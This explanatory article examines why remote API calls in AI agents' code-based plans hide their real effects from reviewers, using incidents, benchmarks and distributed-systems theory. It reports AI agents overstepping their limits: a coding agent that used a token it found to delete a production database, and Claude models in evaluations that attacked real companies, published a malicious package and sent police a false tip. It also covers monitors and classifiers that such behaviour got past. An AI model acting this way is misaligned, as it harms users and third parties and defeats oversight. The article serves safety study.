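# External API Calls and Remote State as Opaque Effects in Code-Based Plans

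## Code-based plans and what a remote call hides from a reader

A code-based plan is a script that an AI agent writes as its plan for a task, and that a person or another program reviews before it runs. The agent is a language model with access to software tools, such as a billing system or an email service. Some lines in the script only compute, for example by adding numbers, sorting a list or putting a sentence together. Other lines are remote calls, which send a request to a program on another system and wait for its answer. A reviewer can check the computing lines by reading them, but can learn much less from reading a remote call, because its consequences depend on data, permissions and code that the script does not contain.

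### Why agents write scripts

Many agents act one step at a time. The model writes a tool's name and arguments in JSON, the software around the model runs the call, and the result goes back into the model's input before it writes the next call. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of a budget check on 20 employees. Making one call at a time takes 20 trips through the model and adds thousands of expense items to its input. A single script can run all 20 lookups in a loop and return only the employees who overspent.

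*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces code-based plans to PAL and Program-of-Thoughts, two methods in which models wrote Python to do arithmetic, and then to CodeAct, a 2024 system in which agents wrote their actions in Python. Companies adopted the approach in late 2025, largely to save tokens, the word fragments they use to measure and bill a model's text. *Code Mode*, from the network company Cloudflare, describes turning a set of tools into a programming interface and having the model write code against it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives an example in which the same change cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. A later Cloudflare post by Carey, also titled *Code Mode*, describes putting the company's entire interface of more than 2,500 operations behind two tools, one that searches the operations and one that runs a script, and says that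 "the code acts as a compact plan."

Recent models are good at writing tool calls as scripts. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 309 tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark, and 11 did at least as well with scripts as with JSON calls. The other three, all older OpenAI models, wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their longer scripts. Scripts also scale to more calls. Claude Sonnet 5 started to drop JSON calls when a task needed about 70 at once, while its scripts still made all 100 in the largest test. But the benchmark's tools were stubs, which record their arguments without contacting any service. The scores therefore measure whether a model writes the right function names and arguments, not what the calls would do on a live system.

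### Who reviews the script

What a reviewer can see depends on the product. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a version in which the model writes JavaScript and the response contains the program as readable code. An approval setting can pause the program at a tool call until someone approves it. Anthropic's version runs Python in a sealed container and pauses whenever the code calls one of the developer's tools. The developer's application then receives the pending call together with the script that made it. The script has already started by then, so a developer who wants someone to read the whole plan first has to arrange the review at the first pause, before carrying out the call. OpenAI recommends that models make writes and other sensitive calls directly, outside any script, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary".

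Some research designs separate proposing, judging and executing from the start. In *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), one model role wrote a script, and another checked it against the tools' documentation and returned it for repair. The script could run only once, at the end. Average success across seven models rose from 62% to 86%.

In everyday use, the reviewer is increasingly a program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. These plans are not necessarily scripts, but the gap suggests that people read a whole plan more carefully than one of many permission requests. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission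 requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. Since August 2026, the classifier has reviewed actions by default on most of the company's individual and team subscriptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own work.

Part of the classifier's later improvement came from information that no command contains. After the safety firm Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic's main change was to give it more context about the environment in which a command would run, including whether a code repository was public or private. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Better analysis of the same command text might also have helped.

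### What the text of a plan settles

Suppose a company asks its agent to clear out old unpaid bills and set up a place to archive the billing code. The agent submits this plan:

```python
overdue = billing.list_invoices(status="overdue")
for inv in overdue:
    billing.cancel_invoice(id=inv.id)
    text = "We have cancelled invoice " + inv.number + "."
    mail.send(to=inv.email, body=text)
github.create_repository(name="billing-archive")
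```

The line that begins with `text` is local, and its result depends only on the program text and the inputs. If `inv.number` is "1042", the line produces "We have cancelled invoice 1042." every time it runs, on any machine. Other local code can read the clock or draw a random number, but a reviewer can still find those places in the code and reason about them.

The other calls need a longer description. A remote call takes the form

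(s′, r) = F(s, p, a, e)

Here F is the handler, the server-side code that carries out the call. The remote state s is the data and settings that the called system holds. The call carries a credential, a token or key that identifies the caller, and p is the set of permissions attached to it. The arguments are a, and e covers when the request arrives, what else the server is doing, and any random choice it makes. F produces the new remote state s′ and the response r.

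For `cancel_invoice`, s includes the invoice, the customer's account and any cancellation rules the company has set. The response r might be just the word "cancelled". An effect is any change the call makes outside the script, whether or not the response reports it, so the effects are the differences between s and s′.

The reviewer can read the name of F and the arguments a, but even the arguments are incomplete, because `inv.id` is an expression that has no value until the first call returns. The permissions p are set elsewhere. With Cloudflare's server, for example, the user chooses them when connecting the agent, and the script doesn't record the choice. When the plan runs, the executing program also receives the response r, but usually not the resulting remote state s′, which is what the company cares about. The model that wrote the plan may receive less than the executing program does.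 In Anthropic's version, the individual responses stay inside the running code, and the model receives only the final output.

A reader can still learn a lot from the six lines. The script lists invoices before it cancels any, cancels each invoice before emailing the customer about it, and creates the repository once, at the end, if nothing stops it earlier. The reader can check the literal arguments: the filter is "overdue", the repository name is "billing-archive", and the email has one fixed sentence with a number in it. With n invoices, the plan makes 2n + 2 remote calls. If the script runs where it has no other route to the network, as in OpenAI's runtime, the reader also knows that the calls on the page are the only direct requests it can send.

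The reader cannot tell from the code what n, the number of overdue invoices, will be. The same six lines make 8 calls if there are three overdue invoices and 8,002 if there are 4,000. The code also doesn't show which customers are on the list, what the billing service counts as overdue, whether the credential permits a cancellation, what else happens on the billing system when an invoice is cancelled, or whether the new repository will be public.

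Stricter function types would not fill these gaps. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETAS*, a proposal for an agent programming language, that the types of a function's inputs and outputs do not show what an agent workflow may do along the way. They cite a coding agent that was assigned to review a code change. It left the repository untouched, as it should have, but it also generated an unrelated image and saved it elsewhere on the machine. Anyone who checked just the repository would have concluded that the agent had only read code.

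### Local and remote calls in distributed computing

All the calls in the invoice script look like ordinary function calls because the tools-as-code approach deliberately presents each tool as a function, so that the model can use what it knows about programming. In the early 1990s, designers of distributed systems, whose parts run on separate machines, similarly wanted programmers to write the same code whether an object was in the same program or on another continent. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing*, a report from the computer maker Sun Microsystems, that this could not work. In a remote call, they wrote, "nothing is known about the recipient" beyond the interface it supports. They named four differences between local and remote calls that the shared notation hides.

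The most obvious difference is latency, the time a call takes. In 1994 a remote call was four to five orders of magnitude slower than a local one. Waldo and colleagues considered this the least fundamental difference because faster hardware might one day hide it. Latency matters to a reviewer because a slow plan leaves more time for outside events to affect it. If each call takes a fifth of a second, the invoice script needs about two minutes and forty seconds to process 400 invoices, and the billing system remains in use throughout.

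Memory access also differs. A local program can hold a pointer, the address of a piece of data in its own memory, and change the data through it. That address means nothing on another machine, so `inv` is a copy of a few of the invoice's fields, with an identifier that the billing service can look up. If the script set `inv.status` to "paid", only the copy would change, and the customer would still owe the money.

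Partial failure is harder to hide. When a local program breaks down, either everything in it stops or the operating system can identify which part failed. Between machines, one component can fail while the rest carry on, and no common authority can report which one it was. The caller can't distinguish a broken network link from a crashed computer at the far end. If `cancel_invoice` brings no answer, the server may have cancelled the invoice, changing s′, and the reply r may have been lost on the way back.

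Concurrency, the last of the four, means that other callers act on the same remote state at the same time. A customer can pay invoice 1042 after the script has listed it and before the script cancels it. Local programs with several threads (parts that run side by side) have this problem too, but Waldo and colleagues argued that a programmer can control the order of calls between threads when necessary, and that a single operating system helps coordinate them. Separate machines have no shared operating system to do this.

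"A Note on Distributed Computing" considers it at least conceivable that engineers could mask the differences in latency and memory access between local and remote calls. For partial failure and concurrency, it finds no way to do this without making local programming as hard as remote programming or leaving the failures unhandled. It argues that more reliable components would not help enough either, because some protections have to be part of the interface, such as a request number that lets a server recognise a duplicate. It advises keeping the difference between local and remote calls visible to whoever writes the code.

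Current systems partly follow this advice. In OpenAI's version, every tool call goes through an object named `tools`, so a reader can easily spot the lines that make remote calls. The label shows where the script calls another system, but not what that system does.

### The path of a tool call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. By July 2026, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, the host is the AI application the user runs, and the servers are programs that offer tools.

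Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, describes an exchange that begins when the host sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool: a name, usually a plain-language description, and an input schema that lists the parameters, their types and which are required. The definition can also include an output schema and annotations, which are short hints about how the tool behaves. The host passes the name, description and input schema to the model. To use a tool, the model writes its name and a set of arguments, which the host sends to the server in a `tools/call` request. In the specification's example, a call to `get_weather` with the single argument "New York" returns a line of text reporting a temperature of 72°F and some clouds.

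Remote state stays on the server. In the specification's example, one call creates a shopping cart and returns the identifier "bsk_a1b2c3", and later calls pass that identifier back to add items. A reader of the script sees the identifier, but the script need not show the cart's contents.

The specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs, which are *a* in the formula, before sending them. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes how the host, separately from the model, chooses the handler, which is the program, configuration and running copy that will carry out the request. The `tools/call` message contains the tool's name and arguments but does not identify the handler behind the description that the model read.

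In the last line of the invoice script, the reviewer sees only the tool name, `create_repository`, and one argument, "billing-archive". GitHub's tool also has an optional field that makes a repository private, but the agent has left it out, so the handler fills in the value. Kim and Kang found that two releases of GitHub's own server fill it in differently.

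## How remote data and permissions decide what a call does

Even if no handler changes, the invoice script can do very different things on different days or for different users. What it does depends on the records the billing service holds when it runs, the permissions its credential carries, and the system the name `billing` resolves to.

### Records that a script selects as it runs

The argument `status="overdue"` is a condition that the billing service applies to its own records when the call arrives, so the same approved text might cancel 12 invoices or 340.

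The loop at least allows a check on the number of invoices. A reviewer could ask for a line, right after the first call, that stops the script if `len(overdue)` is greater than 20. That line is local code, so the reviewer can rely on it in every run. But the reviewer needs some idea of the right number to set the limit, and the check would not catch a list of 12 wrong invoices.

Some services also offer bulk operations that change every record meeting a condition in a single call. If the script used a call such as `billing.cancel_all(status="overdue")`, it would have no list of records to count beforehand, and the first sign of a mistake might be a response reporting 340 cancellations.

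Identifiers have the opposite weakness because they specify which record a call will touch but don't describe that record. Suppose the agent looked up the invoices first and then submitted a plan with 12 lines like `billing.cancel_invoice(id="8f21c0")`. The reviewer would know that the plan contains exactly 12 cancellation calls, but not whose invoices they target.

In April 2026, a customer of Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, lost live business data by deleting the wrong volume (virtual disk) through Railway's API, the interface that programs use. antjanlaban (2026) explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, that a database would not start because two volumes were competing for the same place in its file system, so the customer deleted one. The operation, `volumeDelete`, takes the volume's identifier, in this case a long string beginning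 with 8b5062ae. The volume's name, postgres-volume-vnwG, was hardly more informative, and both volumes had the same file path. The important difference was in their contents, which the request did not describe. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

An agent can make identifiers easier to review by looking each one up and listing what it refers to, such as the customer and amount for an invoice, or the size and last use of a volume. This helps only if the service stores something that distinguishes the records. The records may also change while the plan waits for approval.

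### The credential as a hidden input

Developers usually keep the credential out of the script, in a settings file or in the application that runs the agent, because anyone who could read a token in the script could copy and use it. The credential's permissions determine whether the server allows a call, and they can also determine which records the call returns. Suppose the billing service holds the accounts of several regional offices. The same script could then behave in three different ways, depending on the token. With a token for one office, `billing.list_invoices(status="overdue")` might return 12 invoices, and with a token for the whole company it might return 340. With a read-only token, the script would fetch the list and then fail at the first cancellation.

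### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an AI agent deleted the database that PocketOS kept on Railway on April 24, 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before they reach the production system that customers use.

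The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane said he had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services, and did not know it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent Railway a single request, which consisted of the address of its API, the token, and the operation `volumeDelete` with an identifier beginning with 3d2c42fb. Railway's server carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held PocketOS's production database, and the backups attached to the volume disappeared with it. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

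The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the separate payment system continued to bill them.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but nothing in the request could have confirmed or corrected such a guess.

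According to Tom's Hardware, Crane posted on April 27 that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the lost data.

### What the request contained and what Railway's design added

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and agrees that the agent found the token on the customer's machine. He also confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website for managing projects, had 48 hours to undo it.

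The two accounts differ on how far Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was "effectively root". Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (or a single environment within it), and a separate system of detailed permissions for outside apps. PocketOS's token had the broadest level, account-wide access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

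Crane seems to have been wrong about environments and resources, but he may have been largely right about operations. Abdelwahab describes the first three levels as limiting where a token works, but not what it can do there. So a token for managing a production project's domains might still have been able to delete that project's volumes.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the volume itself, so they were deleted with it, and Railway's documentation did warn that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion spread to the backups in a way that made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. Crane published his account before he knew whether recovery was possible, so he described what a customer could see at that point.

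The table separates what the request contained from what depended on Railway's records and server code.

| Question | Where the answer was |
|---|---|
| What operation did the agent ask for? | In the request: `volumeDelete` |
| Which volume? | In the request, but only as an identifier |
| What was on the volume? | In Railway's stored data: PocketOS's production database |
| Did the caller have permission? | In the token's access level, which the request did not state |
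| When would the deletion happen? | In Railway's server code: at once through the API, after 48 hours through the dashboard |
| What would happen to the backups? | In Railway's server code: the deletion extended to them |
| Could anyone recover the data? | In Railway's separate backup system |

A reviewer who saw `volumeDelete` in the request would have had reason enough to stop and ask questions, especially since the task never called for a deletion. They could also have found in Railway's API documentation that the operation was permanent. But they could not have learned from the request or the documentation that this identifier belonged to the production database or that this token had access to it.

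The same request now deletes a volume only after a delay. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. The response does not mention the delay, which has led to confusion. In August, the customer meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions had no effect even though the API returned `true`. Meirelon had kept repeating a request that had already worked, because the volumes stayed on the list while Railway held them for two days.

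### Test systems and real ones

A reader also can't tell from a script whether it will act on a real system. As Tan and colleagues note, the same agent workflow often has to run against live services, test environments and simulations. Developers commonly make this possible by keeping the address out of the code. The name `billing` might lead to a practice copy with invented customers on a programmer's own machine, and to the live service on the company's server. Even a full web address in the script isn't enough to tell, because network settings determine which machine answers.

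On July 18, 2026, during a test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Filling in a form takes the same steps on a practice page as on a police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal.

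More serious confusion arose in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on which systems the model could search. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), an earlier report on three of the incidents, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests.

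The consequences varied:

- The fictional company in one test had almost the same name as a real one. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company's website and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked a credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
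- An internal research model broke into systems that had nothing to do with its test. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It went on to enter an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

The models worked step by step, without a reviewed script, but a reviewer would have faced the same difficulty. The models' task in the tests was to attack a practice target. The same requests became real attacks because of a network setting that was not visible in the requests or the instructions.

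In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. Its researchers tested this by showing the responses that Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions led it to clearly conclude that the system was real. Responses can contain good evidence about the environment, but a program that assumes a simulated environment may still misinterpret it.

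A reviewer can pick up the same false expectation from the agent. Anthropic tested automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A comment in a plan such as `# test server` deserves similar caution, since it records only what the agent believed when it wrote the script.

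Explicit labels from the remote system worked better when the researchers replayed parts of the incidents with edited responses. When they added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original upload method, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. When they added a notice to the real company's site that access was not permitted, Opus 4.7's rate of interacting with the site fell from about 69% to 23% of replays, and most of the remaining interactions were reading. These were short continuations of altered records, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

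A code-based plan could check such labels. If a service reports whether it is a test or production system, the script can read that value first and stop if the system is the wrong one. The reviewer can confirm that the script includes this check.

Correcting the configuration would not have prevented every incident of this kind. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

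### Narrower credentials

After the PocketOS deletion, both sides called for tokens that permit only what a task requires. If the token had been limited to the staging environment, Railway's server would probably have refused the request, whatever the agent believed about the volume. This protection is more reliable than reading the script because it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing anything.

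But a narrow credential only limits the worst case. In the formula (s′, r) = F(s, p, a, e), the permissions p limit which new states s′ the call can produce, but the outcome still depends on the remote state, the arguments and the circumstances of the call. With a token that only allows it to list invoices and cancel overdue ones, the invoice script could no longer delete customer accounts or issue refunds. It could still cancel either 12 or 340 invoices, including one that the company had agreed to leave open.

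The customer who deleted the wrong volume shows this limit. The repair required permission to delete a volume in that project, and a token with only that permission would have let the customer delete either volume. A token restricted to one volume would have prevented the mistake only if the customer had already known which volume to choose.

A narrow token also fails to limit an agent that can find a broader one. Crane didn't give his agent the token it used; the agent found it. An agent therefore has the permissions of every credential it can find, and someone has to remove the ones it shouldn't have. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and doesn't require storing any token on the user's disk.

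Some calls, such as those to many public web forms, need no credential. For these, restricting which addresses the script can reach gives comparable protection. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Like a narrow token, a restricted network rules out some outcomes without showing which of the others will occur.

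How much uncertainty remains depends on the task. An agent that only has to report on overdue invoices can use a token without permission to cancel them, so a reviewer has less reason to worry about which ones it selects. If the agent has to cancel invoices, its token needs that permission, and the reviewer still has to find out which invoices it will cancel.

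## Server behaviour that the call does not mention

Suppose a reviewer has established that a line requests the cancellation of invoice 1042, that the credential permits this, and that the name `billing` refers to the live service. The reviewer still doesn't know what the handler does with the request. It might cancel the invoice and also change other things, or it might do something other than cancel the invoice and still report success.

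### Effects that follow from a write

Most business systems contain code that runs automatically when data changes. The simplest form is a database trigger, which PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior* defines as an instruction to run a particular function whenever a certain type of operation, such as adding, changing or deleting a record, takes place. A trigger on the invoice table might adjust the customer's balance each time an invoice changes. A cascading delete removes the records that depend on a deleted one, so deleting a customer might also delete all their invoices. Company software also runs business rules automatically, which administrators write to suit their own organisation.

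Other effects occur outside the database or happen later. A webhook is a message that a service sends to a pre-registered web address when a certain event occurs. A background job is work that the server queues and often finishes after replying to the caller.

A single `cancel_invoice` call could set off several of these and still return only "cancelled". A trigger might change the customer's balance, a webhook might notify an outside accounting system, and a background job might email the customer. The invoice script sends its own email on the next line, so the customer would then receive two.

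### World of Workflows

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li et al., 2026) tests how well AI agents cope with such effects. Its 234 tasks take place in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts, and agents act through MCP tools. The test system has more than 4,000 business rules, which act immediately on the database, and 55 active workflows, which carry out longer sequences of steps.

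In the main example, company policy forbids giving an employee any asset that requires a higher clearance level than the employee has. An agent has to assign two assets, D and E, to User X, whose clearance matches the level that both require. The agent doesn't know about two workflows in the system:

1. The agent assigns D to User X, and the response reports success.
2. The first workflow runs whenever an assignment changes. User X now has more than three assets, so it lowers their clearance by one level.
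3. The second workflow runs whenever a clearance level changes. It takes away any assets that require more than User X's new level.
4. The agent assigns E, which now requires a higher clearance than User X has. The response reports success again.

As a code-based plan, this would be two assignment lines. A reviewer who looked up the clearance of User X, D and E beforehand could find nothing wrong with either line, because the second assignment is acceptable until the first one runs and changes the facts it depended on.

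Even a routine call can have many effects. In a log shown by Gupta and colleagues, one update to a ServiceNow incident (a reported IT problem) produced 88 changes in four tables. The tool for updating incidents accepts at most 13 fields besides the incident's identifier, so the caller can't have specified most of these changes. Many seem to be harmless bookkeeping, such as records for measuring how quickly staff respond, but a reviewer can't tell from the call whether any of the others matter. The log also leaves out ServiceNow's internal system tables, where some actions cause hundreds more changes.

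In fifty of the benchmark's tasks, an agent must reach a goal, typically in about 13 steps, without breaking the stated policies. Each model tried these tasks with the normal tool responses alone, and with those responses plus a log of every database change, including the old and new values.

| Model | Reached the goal, responses only | Reached it without breaking a policy, responses only | Reached the goal, with the log | Reached it without breaking a policy, with the log |
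|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With 50 tasks, 2% is one success. The log helped every model, but even Sonnet 4.5 broke a policy in nearly half of the tasks where it reached the goal. The log arrives only after each call, so it can help a step-by-step agent choose its next action but can't help someone who reviews a script before it runs. Many organisations restrict access to such logs or avoid the cost of keeping them.

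Another set of 50 tasks is closer to plan review. The model reads a recorded sequence of actions and has to identify which policy was broken and which action broke it. The four models tested were right 4% to 6% of the time when they saw only the actions and tool responses, and 24% to 42% of the time when they also saw the log of changes. A reviewer of an unexecuted plan has less information than the models had in either case, because there are no tool responses yet.

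The models also had trouble predicting what an action would change. Gupta and colleagues scored the overlap between predicted and actual changes, which is the number of changes in both sets divided by the number in either. If a model predicts four changes and eight occur, with three in common, the overlap is 3/9, or 33%. The average overlap was between 18% and 22%. The models often missed side effects, such as the measurement records that appear when someone creates an incident.

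Experts studied the hidden rules and designed sequences of actions to trigger them, so the benchmark measures how agents perform when a hidden effect matters. It doesn't measure how often hidden effects cause trouble in everyday work, and an ordinary week at a company might include few such cases.

### Results from newer models

The models in that study date from late 2025. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) repeated the prediction task with newer ones. For a single action, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an overlap of about 40%, compared with 22% to 32% for the three older models. For sequences of five actions, its overlap fell to about 11%, no better than theirs.

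Nair and colleagues, mostly at ServiceNow, also built a benchmark with invented database tables, so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real ones. Four leading models had an overlap of about 10% when they saw only the action and the data, and about 40% when they could also read the relevant business rules.

The missing rules matter for effects that spread to other tables. Without the rules, the models identified changes to the table they were acting on fairly well, with an overlap of about 57% when a prediction counted as correct if it named the right table and field. For effects that spread to other tables, three of the four models scored zero and Opus 4.6 scored 4%. With the rules, all four scored between 64% and 69% on these effects.

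A reviewer may be able to get these rules. On ServiceNow, administrators store them as ordinary records, and Nair and colleagues built an agent that searches those records before predicting what an action will change. The agent predicted effects on other tables almost as well as models that were given the rules directly. So if a company's agent submits a plan for the company's own system, the reviewing program could first look up the rules attached to each table the plan changes.

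But the reviewing program needs permission to read the rules, and even then it may not be able to predict the result. If two rules write different values to the same field, the final value may depend on the order in which the platform runs them. Both methods scored lower on such conflicts. Customers of an outside billing service usually can't read the server's rules.

In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to discover hidden rules by experiment. Their system looks through earlier runs for unexpected results, proposes an explanation, and tests it on newly created records in a sandbox, a separate copy where mistakes do no harm. It keeps the rules that pass and consults them in later tasks. Separate code checks every proposed action against company policy.

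On 20 tasks from World of Workflows, four 2026 models finished 20% to 35% without breaking a policy when run as plain agents, and 65% to 80% with the full system. Removing the learned rules lowered one model's rate from 75% to 40%, so the rules accounted for much of the gain. The plain agents did better than the 2% to 8% in the original study, but the two sets of tasks differ, and with only 20 tasks, a single task changes the rate by five percentage points. The full system had also practised on other versions of the same ten task types.

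One of the rules it found changed the price of new equipment. An agent registered a server at a cost of $10,500, and the response reported success without mentioning the cost. About a second later, the stored cost became $12,575. The system first guessed that this happened only above $10,000, but a test at $9,000 produced a stored cost of $10,850. Further tests supported a single formula:

stored cost = 1.15 × submitted cost + 500

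If the agent corrected the cost afterwards, the correction stayed. The system also searched a table for a script that made the change and found none, so reading the visible rules might not have revealed this rule. The experiments revealed it, but they depended on a sandbox where the agent could create records freely.

A code-based plan can include the same precaution on a smaller scale. After creating the asset, the script can read back the stored cost and stop if it differs from the requested one. Here it would have to wait more than a second first, because an immediate read could still return $10,500. The check catches changes only in the fields that someone thought to include, so it would not have revealed User X's lower clearance.

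### Requests that a server partly ignores

In the equipment example, the server did what the agent asked and then changed the result. A server can also ignore part of a request from the start. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in commercial services that AI agents use as tools. They made four calls to a service for finding people by job level and company size. All four returned HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with no error message.

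| Call | Number of employees | Job level | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `"51,200"` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| 2 | `"51,200"` | `vice_president` | none |
| 3 | `"51-200"` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| 4 | left out | `vp` | 160,884 |

The service takes a range of employee numbers written with a comma and uses "vp" for vice presidents. Call 1 follows both conventions. Call 2 uses a reasonable synonym for "vp" and returns nobody, the same result it would give if no company of that size had a vice president. Call 3 writes the range with a hyphen and returns the same number of people as call 4, which has no range, so the service apparently discarded the filter. Most of the people call 3 returned work at companies outside the requested size range.

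An empty result may make a careful reader suspicious, but a result of 160,884 people looks ordinary. A reviewer might even find `"51-200"` clearer than `"51,200"`.

### Detecting a discarded filter

Nothing in call 3 or its response reveals the problem. Li and colleagues detect it by comparing three calls that are identical except for one parameter:

- The base call leaves the parameter out.
- The valid call gives it a value that the service accepts.
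- The altered call gives it a slightly different value, such as a synonym or another date format.

The comparison covers the number of results and the first five records from each call. If the altered call matches the valid call, the service treated the variation as equivalent to the valid form. If it matches the base call, the service discarded the parameter. If it returns nothing while the valid call returns records, the service probably searched for a value it doesn't use. In the people-search example, call 4 is the base call, call 1 is the valid call and call 3 is the altered call.

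For the comparison to work, the valid call must return different results from the base call. Otherwise, a working filter would look the same as a discarded one. Live data can also change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042. Li and colleagues therefore ran each base call twice to see how much the results varied when the call stayed the same.

They tested 219 altered values on services from 27 vendors. In 47 cases the service interpreted the altered value correctly. Of the other 172 values, 111 were for parameters with machine-checkable limits, meaning that the input schema listed the allowed values, a format or a numerical range. All 111 produced an error. The remaining 61 were for parameters whose limits appeared only in a written description, and 44 of these failed silently.

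Li and colleagues reached the vendors through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one account, and they disclose an affiliation with it. Monid checks each request against the schema before passing it on. The result shows that a program can enforce a limit that the schema states, and that requests which break an unstated limit often reach the vendor and fail there without an error. It doesn't show that vendors who publish strict schemas handle bad requests better, because Monid's checker produced 110 of the 111 errors. The sample covered only inexpensive calls that read data, so it doesn't represent commercial services in general.

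However, limits that no program can check are common. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of 2,501 public interface descriptions stated at least one limit in prose that was missing from the schema. Only 15% of parameters had any machine-checkable limit, although many, such as a person's name, may not need one.

Incomplete descriptions also lead agents into this kind of failure. One service's description of its department parameter gave only "e.g. 'executive'", although the service accepted at least 18 terms. Twelve models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues put the accepted terms in the schema, no model chose an unaccepted term in 89 attempts.

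Without the list of accepted terms, the models couldn't recover from an empty result. Asked for information security staff, several tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity" or "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". Of 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, only 11 included another attempt with a different value, and none of those succeeded. One model dropped the department filter and received 42,619,384 records, so an agent can itself turn an empty result into an unfiltered one.

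The three-call comparison can also miss errors caused by incomplete documentation. A car-sales service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. In all 23 attempts to find certified pre-owned cars, the models set the filter to "used" and received ordinary used cars. The service did what the call requested, so comparing calls would not reveal the error.

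### Checks that a script can make

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found similar behaviour when they called services directly. They sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public services that researchers use, and 11 failed silently at least once. Ten ignored a misspelled or wrongly named filter and returned the unfiltered count. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which reported 2,921,148 results, about 691 times the correct number of 4,225.

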